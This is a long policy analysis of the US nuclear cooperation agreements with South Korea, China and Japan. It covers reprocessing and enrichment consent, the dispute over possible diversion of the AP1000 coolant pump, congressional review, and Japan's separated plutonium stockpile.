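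The later steps, which separate the transuranics, require further US consent. Under the agreement, the two governments must first finish their joint study and consult through the Commission. They must then conclude that pyroprocessing is technically feasible, economically viable and acceptable on nonproliferation grounds. They must also agree that it would not significantly increase the risk of proliferation and that they would detect any diversion in time. The consent South Korea received in 2015 therefore does not allow it to pyroprocess US-obligated spent fuel at home, even if it keeps the plutonium mixed with other elements.

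Another condition, which was new, requires South Korea to avoid building up more separated actinides, the group of elements that includes plutonium, than it reasonably needs. A former US official told the Arms Control Association that no other agreement contained this provision and that Washington did not "want to see another Japan happen", a reference to Japan's large plutonium stockpile. South Korea had asked for the kind of consent Japan had, and the United States responded with a condition meant to prevent a similar stockpile.

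The advance consent to ship spent fuel to France and Britain was the first that the United States had given South Korea for reprocessing, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials. But the shipments would not by themselves give South Korea access to the plutonium. Kim and Hibbs write that returning it as mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides for reactors, would need separate US consent. Nikitin and Holt reported in 2015 that South Korea had no current plans to use the permission. It gave the South Korean government a concession to present to its public and a possible solution to its spent-fuel storage problem, at little immediate risk to the United States.

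| Activity with US-obligated material | Position under the 2015 agreement |
|---|---|
| Examining irradiated fuel or separating radioisotopes at listed facilities | Approved in advance |
| Electroreduction at specified facilities | Approved in advance, as research |
| The later steps of pyroprocessing in South Korea | Not approved; needs consultations and a further written agreement |
| Enrichment to below 20 percent | Not approved; needs consultations and a further written agreement |
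| Enrichment to 20 percent or more | Outside the route that Article 11 provides |
| Reprocessing in France or Britain | Approved in advance |
| Bringing the recovered plutonium back as mixed-oxide fuel | Needs separate US consent |

South Korea gained more on its other goals. The advance consent for transfers to about forty countries helps its reactor exporters. The United States also took on obligations toward South Korea, including some South Korean consent rights over American activities.

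The promise on fuel supply is weaker than some accounts suggest. *Expanding US-ROK Nuclear Cooperation*, a paper from the research group Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, says the agreement "guaranteed emergency fuel supply mechanisms", but Obama's message describes a duty to "endeavor" to take necessary and feasible steps toward a reliable supply. If the market failed, South Korea could insist that Washington try to help, but probably not that it deliver fuel.

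### The Commission and the Joint Fuel Cycle Study

The High-Level Bilateral Commission gave South Korea a permanent forum to raise questions the negotiators had not resolved. The US deputy secretary of energy and a South Korean vice foreign minister lead it. Its four working groups cover spent fuel, fuel supply, nuclear security, and exports and export controls. Seoul had asked for a group on commercial cooperation.

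The Commission can discuss and evaluate proposals, but consent requires a written agreement between the governments. On the American side, the secretary of energy has the final say on whether consent would significantly increase the risk of proliferation. The Arms Control Association reported that the administration's proliferation assessment called that judgment "subjective". A later secretary could therefore refuse consent even after a favorable technical study.

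Officials launched the Commission in Washington in early March 2016, according to World Nuclear News' *US and South Korea launch new commission* (2016). Breaking Energy's *Statement on First Meeting of the United States-Republic of Korea High Level* (2016) describes how they set up the working groups at its first meeting, in Seoul that April. The Commission met again in January 2017 and August 2018, then stopped meeting regularly. Orta links the break partly to diplomats being occupied with a dispute over reactor designs between KHNP and Westinghouse, the American reactor company. South Korea could make little use of its agreed route to enrichment and pyroprocessing during the break, because that route went through the Commission.

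The technical evidence was supposed to come from the Joint Fuel Cycle Study, which the governments had begun in 2011, during the negotiations. The Idaho National Laboratory and the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute examined the feasibility, cost and proliferation risks of pyroprocessing, as well as other ways of managing spent fuel. American and South Korean experts also cooperated on storage, transport and disposal.

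Engineers can test whether pyroprocessing recovers the expected materials, and inspectors can measure how accurately they could account for plutonium in the molten salt. Cost estimates are less certain because they depend on the price of storage and of the reactors that would use the recovered fuel. Experiments can't establish whether the proliferation risk is acceptable, because that also depends on North Korea and on how other governments would react.

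The study was due to finish in 2021. The new agreement required the governments to consult afterwards "as promptly as possible", so that neither country's nuclear program would be "unduly hampered". But the deadline passed without a large-scale public release of the findings. According to Orta, South Korea's science ministry reported that year that the results were largely inconclusive on whether pyroprocessing was feasible and that more research was needed.

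So the study did not provide the positive finding that South Korea needed before it could ask for advance consent. It also did not show that pyroprocessing was unworkable, a finding that might have allowed Washington to settle the question. Without the detailed results, it is unclear whether the obstacle was the chemistry, the cost or the safeguards. A clear positive result would have helped Seoul, but it would not have removed the American concern about precedent.

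### Why the negotiators succeeded in 2015

Because their agreement was due to expire in 2014, the US and South Korea began negotiating more than three years ahead, but they didn't reach a new agreement in time. Both governments wanted to avoid a lapse, and Congress was willing to give them more time. Neither government could credibly threaten to let cooperation end, so neither had to give up its position on consent. Corker described the extension as accommodating "a failure to agree on new terms".

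The second date, 19 March 2016, probably put more pressure on the negotiators, because they had already used one extension and a new agreement needed time in Congress. The 2015 agreement entered into force 162 days after Obama submitted it. At that pace, he would have had to submit it by early October 2015 to avoid a gap between agreements. The negotiators finished a few months before that.

Countryman gave the extension much of the credit. He told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the extra time let negotiators go over every sentence and keep a technical agreement from becoming "a political football in either capital". He thought South Korean negotiators were perhaps more worried than his own team about how the text would look at home. This fits Kim's account from October 2014, when the governments seemed close to agreement. She thought the hardest remaining task might be persuading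 the South Korean public to accept less than Seoul had demanded.

The two-year extension did not change the American position on consent. The 2015 agreement left the decision for later, as Einhorn had described in 2013. Its terms also resemble the compromises Kim listed in 2014: reprocessing in a third country, help with fuel supply, easier retransfers for exporters, and further talks on enrichment and pyroprocessing during the life of the agreement. The extension seems to have mattered mainly because it gave the South Korean government time to accept a postponement and secure enough other benefits to defend it.

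Postponement was therefore probably the most important of the three. Without it, one government would have had to give way on its central demand. A congressional analyst told the Arms Control Association that the structure was "intended to allow each side to spin it positively". Washington could say that it had not given advance consent, and Seoul could say that Washington had not refused forever. But the offer to decide later was available in 2013, and Seoul accepted it only alongside the Commission, the research permissions and the gains for its exporters.

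Critics thought the United States had given up too much to get the postponement. Corker argued that it left a "bread trail" toward reprocessing. South Korea would invest in pyroprocessing, and a future administration that refused consent would then appear to have acted in bad faith. He also believed the real issue was Japan, and that each concession would lead another country to demand the same. A former congressional staffer worried that officials would find it harder to refuse a friend than an enemy. Countryman replied that the United States had made no promise, and that South Korea would do the research alone if the United States refused to cooperate. He denied that parity with Japan had been an explicit demand, though he accepted that both teams were aware of the comparison.

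Corker's fear has not come true so far. The study ended without a clear result, and the United States has not given the consent he thought would be hard to refuse. In 2026 Orta still considered advance approval unlikely, even though Washington and Seoul had returned to the subject at a summit the year before. Most of the frustration has been in Seoul, where officials complain about the Commission's long break. The South Korean government is again asking for permission to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, nine years before the agreement's first term ends.

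## China: the 2015 renewal and the diversion allegations

China's first nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States ran for 30 years, but American companies could not export reactors or fuel under it for the first 12. When President Reagan sent the agreement to Congress in July 1985, China had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many members worried about what it might sell to other countries. Congress approved the agreement but barred export licenses until the president certified that China met certain conditions, which no president did until 1998.

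### Twelve years without exports

The 1985 dispute was partly about reprocessing. Under Article 5(2), if China wanted to enrich or reprocess US-obligated material, the two governments would consult at once and "seek agreement within six months on long-term arrangements". The Reagan administration told Congress that China could not go ahead over a US objection, but the article did not say so clearly. The Congressional Research Service explains that Congress therefore required the president to certify that a duty to consider Chinese requests favorably would not prejudice the US answer. He also had to certify that China's nonproliferation policies were adequate.

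After the Tiananmen Square crackdown in 1989, Congress suspended nuclear cooperation and required another certification. China meanwhile changed much of the conduct Congress had objected to. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, promised in 1996 not to assist nuclear facilities outside IAEA safeguards, and in 1997 canceled the transfer of a uranium conversion plant to Iran. President Clinton signed the certifications in January 1998.

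Assistant Secretary Countryman later credited the conditions with some of this progress, telling a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing on 12 May 2015 that China had made specific commitments because of the standards Congress set. One was to publish, for the first time, a list of the nuclear and dual-use goods it controlled. China had other reasons to change, including a presidential summit in 1997, so the conditions were probably only one cause. Imposing them also cost the United States little, because no American company had sold anything under the agreement yet and the delay affected only potential sales.

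By 2015, a similar delay would have interrupted work in progress. In 2007 Westinghouse, by then mostly owned by Toshiba of Japan, had agreed to supply China with four of its most advanced reactors, the AP1000, in a contract announced at $8 billion, and to transfer the technology so that Chinese companies could eventually build the reactors themselves. All four were still under construction when the US and Chinese governments had to replace the old agreement, which was due to expire on 30 December 2015.

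### The coolant pump

The diversion allegation concerned the AP1000's reactor coolant pump, which pushes water through the reactor core and on to the steam generators, where heat from the core makes steam for the turbine. In many pumps, a rotating shaft runs through the casing to a motor outside, and seals around the shaft hold back the hot, pressurized water. The AP1000 uses a canned pump, which has its motor inside the same sealed casing and so needs no shaft seals.

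A nuclear submarine also needs pumps to cool its reactor, and it depends on being hard to hear. Vibration from a pump can travel through its mountings and pipes to the hull and then into the sea, where another navy's sonar may detect it. The crew can't switch the cooling system off to hide, because the reactor needs cooling whenever it is running. A quieter pump therefore makes the submarine harder to find.

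Curtiss-Wright, an American manufacturer, made canned pumps for US Navy submarines and supplied a scaled-up version for the AP1000. China allegedly copied the civilian pump, or used knowledge gained from it, to make its submarines quieter. Chinese engineers would have had to scale the design back down and reproduce the materials and workmanship that make the pump run smoothly.

In May 2007, eight years before the renewal, Representative Ed Royce and three colleagues wrote to the defense secretary about this risk, and Bush administration officials played it down. Henry Sokolski, who directs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a research group, recounts this history in a July 2015 brief, *US-China Civilian Nuclear Cooperative (123) Agreement*. In 2008 his center asked two specialists in naval reactors to assess the danger, and they concluded that there was a risk of military diversion.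 A congressional advisory commission heard similar evidence that August.

The claim that diversion had happened became prominent after the Senate hearing in May 2015. Senator Robert Menendez asked Countryman whether China could reverse-engineer the pumps and whether its military was trying to divert the technology. Countryman replied that he had information on this and had discussed it at a classified briefing the night before. He agreed that it was necessary, not merely wiser, to keep the answer classified. Senator Edward Markey then asked whether a transfer to China's naval program would violate the 1985 agreement. Countryman said it would violate both that agreement and the new one.

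That was an answer to a hypothetical question. Corker, the committee's chairman, still said a little later that the witnesses "clearly state that China is in violation of the existing agreement". Neither witness had said so in open session. Countryman had said there was "no doubt" that China would try to benefit militarily from technology transfers, and that export licensing was meant to stop it. He also acknowledged that China was building reactors in Pakistan against the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, but he distinguished this from a breach of the 123 agreement. Corker may have been relying on the classified briefing.

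Officials still did not address the point publicly afterwards. Senator Marco Rubio asked in writing when the government had first learned of a potential diversion, and Countryman referred him to the intelligence agencies. The subject came up again on 16 July at *Reviewing the U.S. China Civil Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2015), a joint hearing of two subcommittees of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. When asked about the pumps, Frank Klotz, the under secretary of energy for nuclear security, offered to continue the discussion in private. Countryman referred members to an earlier closed briefing by naval propulsion experts.

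Sokolski told the same hearing that officials were now saying China had "probably diverted the pump technology" but would not quite state it as fact because that would raise legal issues. His brief is inconsistent about how certain the diversion is. He answers "No" when asked whether China was complying with the 1985 agreement, but elsewhere describes technology that China is "suspected of having diverted".

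The legal difficulty he mentioned was real, because exports must stop if the president finds a material violation and does not waive the cutoff. Publicly confirming a diversion could have forced Obama to choose between ending the trade and openly excusing the violation while Congress was reviewing the renewal. But the officials' silence is weak evidence either way, because they would also have avoided the subject to protect intelligence sources or details of American submarines, even if they had found no diversion.

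Other public evidence is only suggestive. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five members of the Chinese military for hacking American companies, and the stolen information included material on the AP1000. This showed that the Chinese military wanted Westinghouse's designs, but the hearings did not establish that the hackers took pump designs or that a submarine builder received them. China also had a commercial motive to learn how to make the pump. Sokolski noted that it had complained of defects in the American pumps and wanted to make its own. His brief cites two specialists at the US Naval War College who wrote in 2015 that China was still well behind in making submarines quiet, which suggests that any copying had not yet closed the gap.

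### The administration's defense of renewal

Countryman told the Senate that the new agreement was not a favor to either country, and told the House that it was not a way to extract concessions on other subjects.

Several members of Congress thought the United States should have used the renewal as leverage over China. They were especially angry about Li Fangwei, also known as Karl Lee, a Chinese businessman whom the United States had indicted for dealings connected with Iran's missile program. Markey said he found it hard to believe that a government able to jail journalists and shut down websites could not stop one arms dealer. Countryman conceded that China lacked the political will and the enforcement capacity to control its exporters. He had pressed Beijing about this in regular talks, but American negotiators had not raised it when negotiating the agreement.

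Menendez suggested a condition like those of 1985. Before licensing any reactors beyond the first four, the president would have to certify that China was fully cooperating in stopping missile exports to Iran and North Korea. Countryman answered that he could certify that the trend was improving, but not that he was completely satisfied. A strict version of this condition would probably have halted new reactor sales, at least for a time. When Menendez asked whether the United States wanted the renewal more than China did, Countryman said he did not know.

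He argued for renewal largely by describing what would happen if the agreement lapsed. American companies would lose new business, and China would probably suspend talks on export controls. Companies with joint ventures in China would also lose the technology and hardware they had already provided, because the US government had no right to demand it back when the agreement expired. Klotz added that the Department of Energy trained more than 100 Chinese officials a year in export controls, and that American visitors gained access to Chinese nuclear sites.

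Both officials said that other countries would take over the business, naming France, Russia, Japan and South Korea. Sokolski disagreed, arguing that the French reactor exporter Areva was in severe financial difficulty, that Japanese and South Korean companies depended on American technology, and that China had strategic reasons not to rely on Russia. If he was right, Washington could have bargained harder. But its leverage was likely to decline, because it came partly from technology that Westinghouse was already teaching Chinese companies to reproduce.

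Representative Dana Rohrabacher, a Republican, distrusted the assurances for a different reason. In the 1990s he had voted to let Chinese rockets launch American satellites after officials promised that no sensitive technology would leak. He told the hearing that a major transfer of missile technology had followed. He thought the witnesses were sincere but doubted that the government could keep their promises.

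### What the sales were worth

The $8 billion that members quoted was the announced value of the 2007 reactor contract alone. Daniel Lipman of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that total sales under the 1985 agreement were about $12 billion. He said another $30 billion to $60 billion was under negotiation, and that the new agreement might bring several billion dollars a year.

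Much of this money would not go to American workers or companies. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States was doing about 30 percent of the work under the existing contracts. Countryman's written testimony gave a smaller share for the next six reactors, which Westinghouse valued at $25 billion, with potential American exports of $2.5 billion.

The job estimates also suggest that the benefit would decline. A law firm representing the nuclear industry calculated that the existing contracts supported about 8,000 direct American jobs. It expected the next wave of up to 20 reactors to support only 2,000 to 2,500, because Chinese companies would make more of the parts. The same had happened in South Korea after it signed a similar contract for American reactor technology in the 1980s. American suppliers initially earned several hundred million dollars from each South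 Korean reactor, but only about $100 million by 2006.

Lipman estimated a much higher 30,000 to 35,000 direct jobs over the life of the new agreement. The two forecasts cover different periods and probably different kinds of sales, so they do not directly conflict. But Lipman's depended on American companies continuing to win business in China for 30 years, even though China intended to replace them.

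### How the terms changed

The new text tightened some US controls and relaxed others.

| Subject | 1985 agreement | 2015 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | No advance consent; the governments consult and seek agreement within six months | Advance consent to below 20 percent, at facilities covered by China's IAEA agreement |
| Reprocessing | No advance consent; the same consultations | Advance consent, usable only after the governments agree on arrangements |
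| IAEA safeguards on US-supplied material | Not required; a 1987 memorandum provided for visits and exchanges of information | Required under China's agreement with the IAEA |
| Technology transfers | Separate Chinese assurances for each authorization | Assurances under the agreement itself, with pre-approved technologies and recipients |
| Response to a violation | End cooperation | Suspend or end cooperation |
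| Duration | 30 years | 30 years |

The clearest relaxation was that China may now enrich US-obligated uranium to below 20 percent without further US consent. Countryman argued that refusing would have no practical effect, because China already had its own enrichment and reprocessing plants. American officials had used similar reasoning to explain why they gave Japan a consent that they denied South Korea. Countryman expected China to enrich the material in one of two Russian-built plants where the IAEA already applied safeguards.

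The witnesses disagreed about reprocessing. Klotz wrote in his statement that China could not reprocess US-obligated material without prior US approval. Sokolski said China had received blanket advance consent and did not need to ask each time. Article 6 of the 2015 text supports part of each account. The Congressional Research Service reports that in Article 6(2) the two governments agree that reprocessing may take place at safeguarded facilities, subject to a further agreement on physical protection, environmental protection and other arrangements. It classes this as advance consent, like the consent India and Euratom received.

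China therefore needs one more agreement with Washington before it can start reprocessing, but after that it does not need permission for each batch of spent fuel. Countryman confirmed this in a written answer and said the further agreement would also settle where the reprocessing could happen. Until then, the United States can still prevent reprocessing by declining to agree. But Washington has already accepted reprocessing in principle, so it would probably find it harder to argue that China should not reprocess at all, which was a reason it could have given for refusing under the 1985 text. Sokolski was correct that China received better terms than Russia, whose agreement with the United States still requires case-by-case approval.

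The requirement to use safeguarded facilities is less strict than it sounds. As a nuclear-weapon state, China gives the IAEA a list of facilities eligible for inspection, and the IAEA may inspect some, all or none of them. According to Sokolski's brief, China can also remove a facility from the list. Countryman expected any reprocessing to happen in a plant that Areva was negotiating to build, and said safeguards there would be as thorough as in a country without nuclear weapons.

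How much this mattered depended on whether China might want the plutonium for weapons. The Congressional Research Service thought this improbable, because China already had an estimated 1.8 metric tons of military plutonium and the Pentagon expected China's nuclear force to remain limited. Sokolski warned that over 30 years China might want several thousand warheads. The forecast of a limited force has proved unreliable. The Pentagon's 2024 report on China's military estimated that China had more than 600 warheads, up from the roughly 250 that the Congressional Research Service cited in 2015. That growth does not show that China used any US-obligated plutonium, but it weakens the assumption behind the American consent.

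The administration claimed that the new procedure for technology transfers was both stricter and faster. Previously the State Department had to obtain assurances from Beijing for each authorization, and Klotz said that waiting for them slowed the process. Under the 2015 agreement, the two governments keep lists of approved technologies and recipients and update them every year. The agreement now covers the assurances, so misuse of the technology would violate it. Officials from both countries must also train companies in the rules.

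If the delay came from waiting for Beijing, decisions could be faster without weaker reviews. Klotz promised that American agencies would still examine every application. But Matt Salmon, who chaired the House hearing, asked why the United States would streamline transfers to a country that had probably broken its previous pledge. Sokolski wanted the president to certify that the lists would not replace existing reviews, and argued that the administration could easily agree to this if Klotz was right.

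Neither text fully settled when a Chinese reactor based on an American design stops counting as American. China was developing a larger version of the AP1000, the CAP1400, and hoped to export it. Klotz said China would need US consent to export any American technology in it, but officials would have to judge heavily modified designs case by case. Representative Gerald Connolly called this a hole big enough for a Chinese lawyer to drive a big military truck through. Sokolski said China claimed the design was entirely its own. He wanted the government to publish a definition instead of leaving the question largely to the companies selling the technology.

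### Why Congress did not block it

Rubio and Senator Tom Cotton introduced a resolution against the agreement on 15 July 2015, the day before the House hearing and about two weeks before the review period ended. The resolution went onto the Senate calendar automatically, but the Senate did not act on it. Obama could have vetoed it even if both chambers had passed it.

The resolution also lacked support from likely backers. Sokolski was among the most critical witnesses, yet he told the House that blocking the agreement would be a mistake. His brief estimated that only a few members were considering voting against the agreement. Most critics wanted conditions on it, as in 1985.

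Refusing to renew the agreement would have had immediate economic costs in many congressional districts. The industry said the existing contracts supported work in 20 states, and three large unions backed renewal. South Carolina was building its own AP1000 reactors, and its companies wanted to learn from the Chinese projects. One of the state's representatives, Joe Wilson, sponsored a resolution approving the agreement. The benefits of refusing were harder to demonstrate. The strongest evidence of diversion, if it existed, was classified, and ending the agreement would not have recovered any pump designs that China already had.

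Attaching conditions to the agreement had more support. Sokolski told the House that his conditions would not require China's approval or delay the agreement. But his brief proposed forbidding reprocessing until the president had secured China's agreement to case-by-case consent. The two statements are compatible only if China's approval was needed for reprocessing to begin but not for trade to continue. Since Article 6 already requires further arrangements, American negotiators could insist on case-by-case consent when negotiating them.

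Sharon Squassoni of the Center for Strategic and International Studies proposed that the administration report to Congress more regularly on what China had done to separate civilian from military nuclear work and on how the faster transfer procedure was operating. She also proposed that the president certify every five years that China was improving its export controls. Lipman accepted most of the reporting but wanted the agreement to proceed without restrictions on trade. Separately, the House Armed Services Committee addressed the submarine problem more directly. It added a provision to its defense bill requiring the head of the Navy and the director of national intelligence to assess the military implications of nuclear technology exports to any country with a nuclear-powered navy.

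Congress attached none of these conditions to the agreement during the review period, which ended on 31 July. Obama could then bring the agreement into force. Congress could still pass a law restricting nuclear exports at any time, but lawmakers had less reason to give the subject time without an approaching deadline.

### Would a shorter term have kept more control?

Rubio asked whether the administration had considered a term of less than 30 years, given the concerns about violations. Countryman replied that a shorter term would give the United States no new benefits and make planning harder for American suppliers. Washington could already refuse licenses, suspend cooperation after a violation, or terminate the agreement with a year's notice.

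He was right about the power to stop exports. The United States restricted nuclear exports to China in 2018, three years into the new term. A shorter term would not have recovered transferred knowledge either. Westinghouse had already handed over about 75,000 technical documents as part of its original sale, according to Sokolski's brief.

But Countryman's answer left out that the expiry of the 1985 agreement had required the administration, in 2015, to submit its assessment of the risks, brief members in private and answer questions in public. When members raised the pump risk in 2007, officials could reassure them and continue as before. Corker had said at the Senate hearing that Congress should periodically review agreements of such consequence, and he thanked the administration for choosing a fixed term over an unlimited one. A ten-year term would have required another review by 2025.

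A shorter term would also have let Washington seek changes sooner. It cannot withdraw the advance consent for enrichment before 2045 unless China agrees or the United States ends the whole agreement. Even at expiry, its bargaining position would depend on how much China still needed from American companies. In 2015, the United States reached the expiry date with a serious allegation of diversion unresolved, and China still obtained another 30 years and a more generous consent clause.

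A ten-year agreement could also cost American suppliers sales. The reactors that China ordered in 2007 were still unfinished eight years later, so such an agreement could easily expire in the middle of a project. A Chinese utility might therefore choose a supplier whose government offered more certainty. Washington would also find it difficult to let the agreement lapse, because American companies would again have work under way.

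Squassoni's five-year certification could have given Congress more frequent reviews without putting an early end date on the agreement. She did not say in her oral testimony what would happen if a president could not certify that China had improved. If exports had to stop, suppliers would face much the same uncertainty as under a five-year agreement. If exports could continue, Congress would learn more about China's conduct but gain no new power over the trade.

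## Japan: the 2018 automatic extension and the plutonium stockpile

Japan's nuclear agreement with the United States completed its first 30 years on 17 July 2018, and neither government asked to change it. Japan wanted to keep its advance consent to reprocess, which Washington had refused to give South Korea three years earlier. But decades of reprocessing had left Japan with about 47 metric tons of separated plutonium, far more than its reactors could use in the near future.

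### From case-by-case approval to advance consent

According to AP, the United States first supplied Japan in 1955, with six kilograms of enriched uranium for research, and for more than thirty years afterwards Japan needed US permission for almost every step. From 1978, it needed separate US approval each time it wanted to send spent fuel to Europe for reprocessing.

Japan wanted the plutonium for fast breeder reactors, which make more plutonium from uranium-238 than they consume. Breeders would have let Japan, which has almost no uranium of its own, get far more energy from the fuel it imported. But a breeder needs a large load of plutonium to start, so Japan expected to reprocess spent fuel for years in advance. Washington could have delayed the whole program by refusing a reprocessing request during that time.

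The Reagan administration accepted this plan. Gilinsky and Sokolski (2018), in *Make US-Japanese nuclear cooperation stable again*, trace this to an earlier US decision to let the Euratom countries reprocess American fuel. Reagan was reluctant to treat one close ally worse than the others. In 1982 Under Secretary of State Richard Kennedy told the Senate that Washington would not "inhibit or set back" reprocessing in countries with advanced nuclear programs where it posed no proliferation risk.

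The two governments put the consent in an implementing agreement that accompanied the main agreement of 1988. It allowed reprocessing in British and French plants and in Japan, including in plants Japan had not yet built. Montgomery notes that the consent also covers enrichment. Japan needed further permission to bring the separated plutonium back from Europe. Kerr and Nikitin write that the Department of Energy approved a Japanese request for 30 years of sea shipments, effective October 1988.

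American officials therefore lost a regular chance to ask what Japan would do with the plutonium. Under the old procedure, before approving a utility's next shipment, they could have asked how it planned to use the plutonium if it had no suitable reactor.

The Reagan administration consented to 30 years of Japanese reprocessing on the basis of a single judgment of the proliferation risk. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, objected that nobody could say "with any degree of confidence" that officials would be able to apply the 1978 law's timely-warning test over such a period. They told Congress that the agreement violated the law, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee urged the administration to renegotiate it. The administration went ahead with the agreement, and Congress did not block it.

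Gilinsky and Sokolski agree with the auditors. They argue that a technically advanced country that had prepared in secret could probably arm nuclear weapons within weeks of taking plutonium from its store, too fast for other governments to respond. In their account, officials treated confidence in Japan as a substitute for warning time. The law left some room for this, since it makes timely warning the "foremost consideration" but not the only one. The officials' confidence has been justified so far. But the auditors had objected that no later check would be required, and none was made for the next 30 years.

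Japan is the only country without nuclear weapons whose individual agreement with the US allows it to reprocess. Under the Euratom agreement, the US gives similar consent to a group that includes Germany and other countries without nuclear weapons, so the Japan Times's 2018 description of Japan as the only such country allowed to reprocess is true only of individual agreements.

### Why neither government reopened the agreement

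By 2018 the original reason for the consent had largely disappeared. Japan had built no commercial breeders and had scrapped its prototype, Monju, which had hardly operated. Senior officials in the Obama administration had expressed misgivings about how much plutonium Japan held, according to Nikkei Asian Review's *Japan and US to extend civilian nuclear pact*.

The Trump administration nonetheless left the agreement unchanged. Nikkei Asian Review's *US to extend nuclear cooperation deal with Japan* reported that Deputy Energy Secretary Dan Brouillette told journalists in Tokyo in October 2017 that there were no grounds for renegotiating it. A State Department spokesperson said in January 2018 that Washington did not intend to cancel the agreement or seek a new one. Nikkei linked this to a change in American priorities. Trump's nuclear strategy focused on expanding the role of American weapons,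 and his officials had not publicly objected to Japan's reprocessing.

Japan wanted the agreement to continue because its fuel policy depended on the US consent it contained. Without the agreement, Japan would have had to obtain separate US authorization for each part of the recycling process, which the Japanese government thought would effectively cripple the program. Renegotiating was also risky, because American negotiators could have asked for limits on the plutonium and a new agreement would have had to go through Congress.

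The extension still left Japan's position less secure than before, because from July 2018 either government could end the agreement on six months' notice. Foreign Minister Taro Kono called the nuclear relationship with the United States "unstable" for this reason in June 2018. Gilinsky and Sokolski found it extraordinary that a foreign minister would say this about a central part of the alliance. They add that US officials had privately pressed Tokyo to reduce its plutonium only days before.

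On the day of the extension, Kono told reporters that Japan had to reduce the stockpile to keep the agreement stable. He said Japan needed to make concrete efforts to remove doubts about its plutonium program. AP suggested that the stockpile had become more awkward because Washington was trying to persuade North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons.

The United States did not ask to change the agreement, but it apparently did ask Japan to reduce its plutonium stockpile. Montgomery cites a Nikkei report that Washington had demanded efforts to do so before the extension. Neither government published such a demand, and there is no public evidence that American officials threatened to terminate the agreement. Kono's remarks are the best evidence that the new notice period mattered, since he mentioned it himself and linked the future of the agreement to the plutonium.

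### The 47 tons and the figure of 6,000 bombs

Only about 10 of the 47 tons were in Japan. The rest was in Britain and France, whose plants had extracted it from spent fuel under contracts with Japanese utilities. The utilities owned the plutonium but had not brought it to Japan, because they were supposed to receive it as mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel.

Montgomery and AP both reported that the stockpile was enough for about 6,000 nuclear weapons. The figure follows from dividing 47,000 kilograms by 8 kilograms per weapon, which gives 5,875. For its inspections, the IAEA assumes that a country might be able to make one bomb from 8 kilograms of plutonium, including an allowance for material lost in manufacturing. Gilinsky and Sokolski estimated that a stockpile of 45 tons was enough for nearly 9,000 bombs, or about 5 kilograms each, which implies a more efficient design.

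Both numbers overstate what Japan could have done quickly, because most of the plutonium was in Britain and France, which would have had to release it. The 10 tons in Japan were enough for about 1,250 bombs at 8 kilograms each.

AP also called the plutonium "weapons-grade", which is wrong. Weapons-grade plutonium is normally more than 90 percent plutonium-239. In Japan's stockpile, the isotopes that readily sustain a chain reaction make up about two-thirds of the total, according to *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2026). The plutonium came from fuel that had spent years in power reactors, where other isotopes build up. One of them, plutonium-240, emits neutrons spontaneously. In a simple bomb, these neutrons can start the chain reaction before the plutonium is fully compressed, so the bomb blows apart with much less than its intended force. Reactor-grade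 plutonium also gives off more heat and radiation, which makes it harder to handle.

The US Department of Energy concluded in 1997 that reactor-grade plutonium can be used in weapons, though some defenders of recycling disagree and no country is known to have built its arsenal from it. The Department judged that even a first-generation design would reliably yield one or a few kilotons, enough to devastate the center of a city, and that an advanced nuclear-weapon state could make reactor-grade plutonium perform about as well as weapons-grade. The IAEA uses the same "significant quantity", 8 kilograms, for both grades. A Japanese government that wanted weapons might well prefer to make better plutonium, for example by unloading reactor fuel early, but that would take time, and the plutonium in the stockpile is already separated.

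### The July 2018 policy

On 31 July 2018, two weeks after the extension, the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, the government body that sets the general direction of nuclear policy, adopted a new policy under which Japan would reduce its plutonium stockpile. Japan already had a principle of not possessing plutonium without a specific purpose, but this did little to limit the quantity, because a utility could give future use in a reactor as the purpose. Montgomery reported that the new policy would cap plutonium production, but that the Commission had given no timeline and few specifics.

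The policy works mainly through yearly plans. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, the company building the reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in northern Japan, publishes how much fuel the plant could technically process. The utilities publish how much plutonium they expect to load into reactors. A public body compares the two and sets how much Rokkasho may process, in a plan that the industry minister must approve. Japan Nuclear Fuel acknowledges that its final operating plan must follow that decision. The government can therefore stop the plant from producing more plutonium than the utilities expect to use.

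The government has less control over plutonium consumption than over reprocessing. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) "strongly requests" that companies use more plutonium at home and reduce what they hold abroad, but using it requires licensed reactors and fuel made for them. The stockpile could therefore stay high even if the minister permitted no new reprocessing.

The target is also loose. The Commission wants the stockpile reduced to the level that Rokkasho and related plants need to operate properly. It takes about four years to turn newly recovered plutonium into fuel and deliver it to a power station. If Rokkasho recovered 3.2 tons a year, as Japan Nuclear Fuel plans for 2030, almost 13 tons would be between recovery and delivery at any time. Japan could follow the policy and still keep more separated plutonium on its territory than it does now.

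The policy also included openness about what the plutonium is for. The yearly plans have made it easier to compare intended production with intended use. But in *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory*, Matsukubo complains that the official figures on existing holdings have become less detailed since the release for the end of 2022. They now combine the holdings of Japan Nuclear Fuel with those of JAEA, the state research agency. He expects the figures to become even harder to interpret if Rokkasho opens. Matsukubo writes for the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a Japanese group that opposes nuclear power.

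### The stockpile since 2018

Japan's yearly official reports show the following holdings of separated plutonium, in metric tons. CNIC's *State of Separated Plutonium* (2025) collects the recent figures. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| End of year | Total | In Japan | In Britain and France |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 47.3 | 10.5 | 36.7 |
| 2018 | 45.7 | 9.0 | 36.7 |
| 2019 | 45.5 | 8.9 | 36.6 |
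| 2020 | 46.1 | 8.9 | 37.2 |
| 2021 | 45.8 | 9.3 | 36.5 |
| 2022 | 45.1 | 9.3 | 35.9 |
| 2023 | 44.5 | 8.6 | 35.8 |
| 2024 | 44.4 | 8.6 | 35.8 |
| 2025 | 44.4 | 9.9 | 34.5 |

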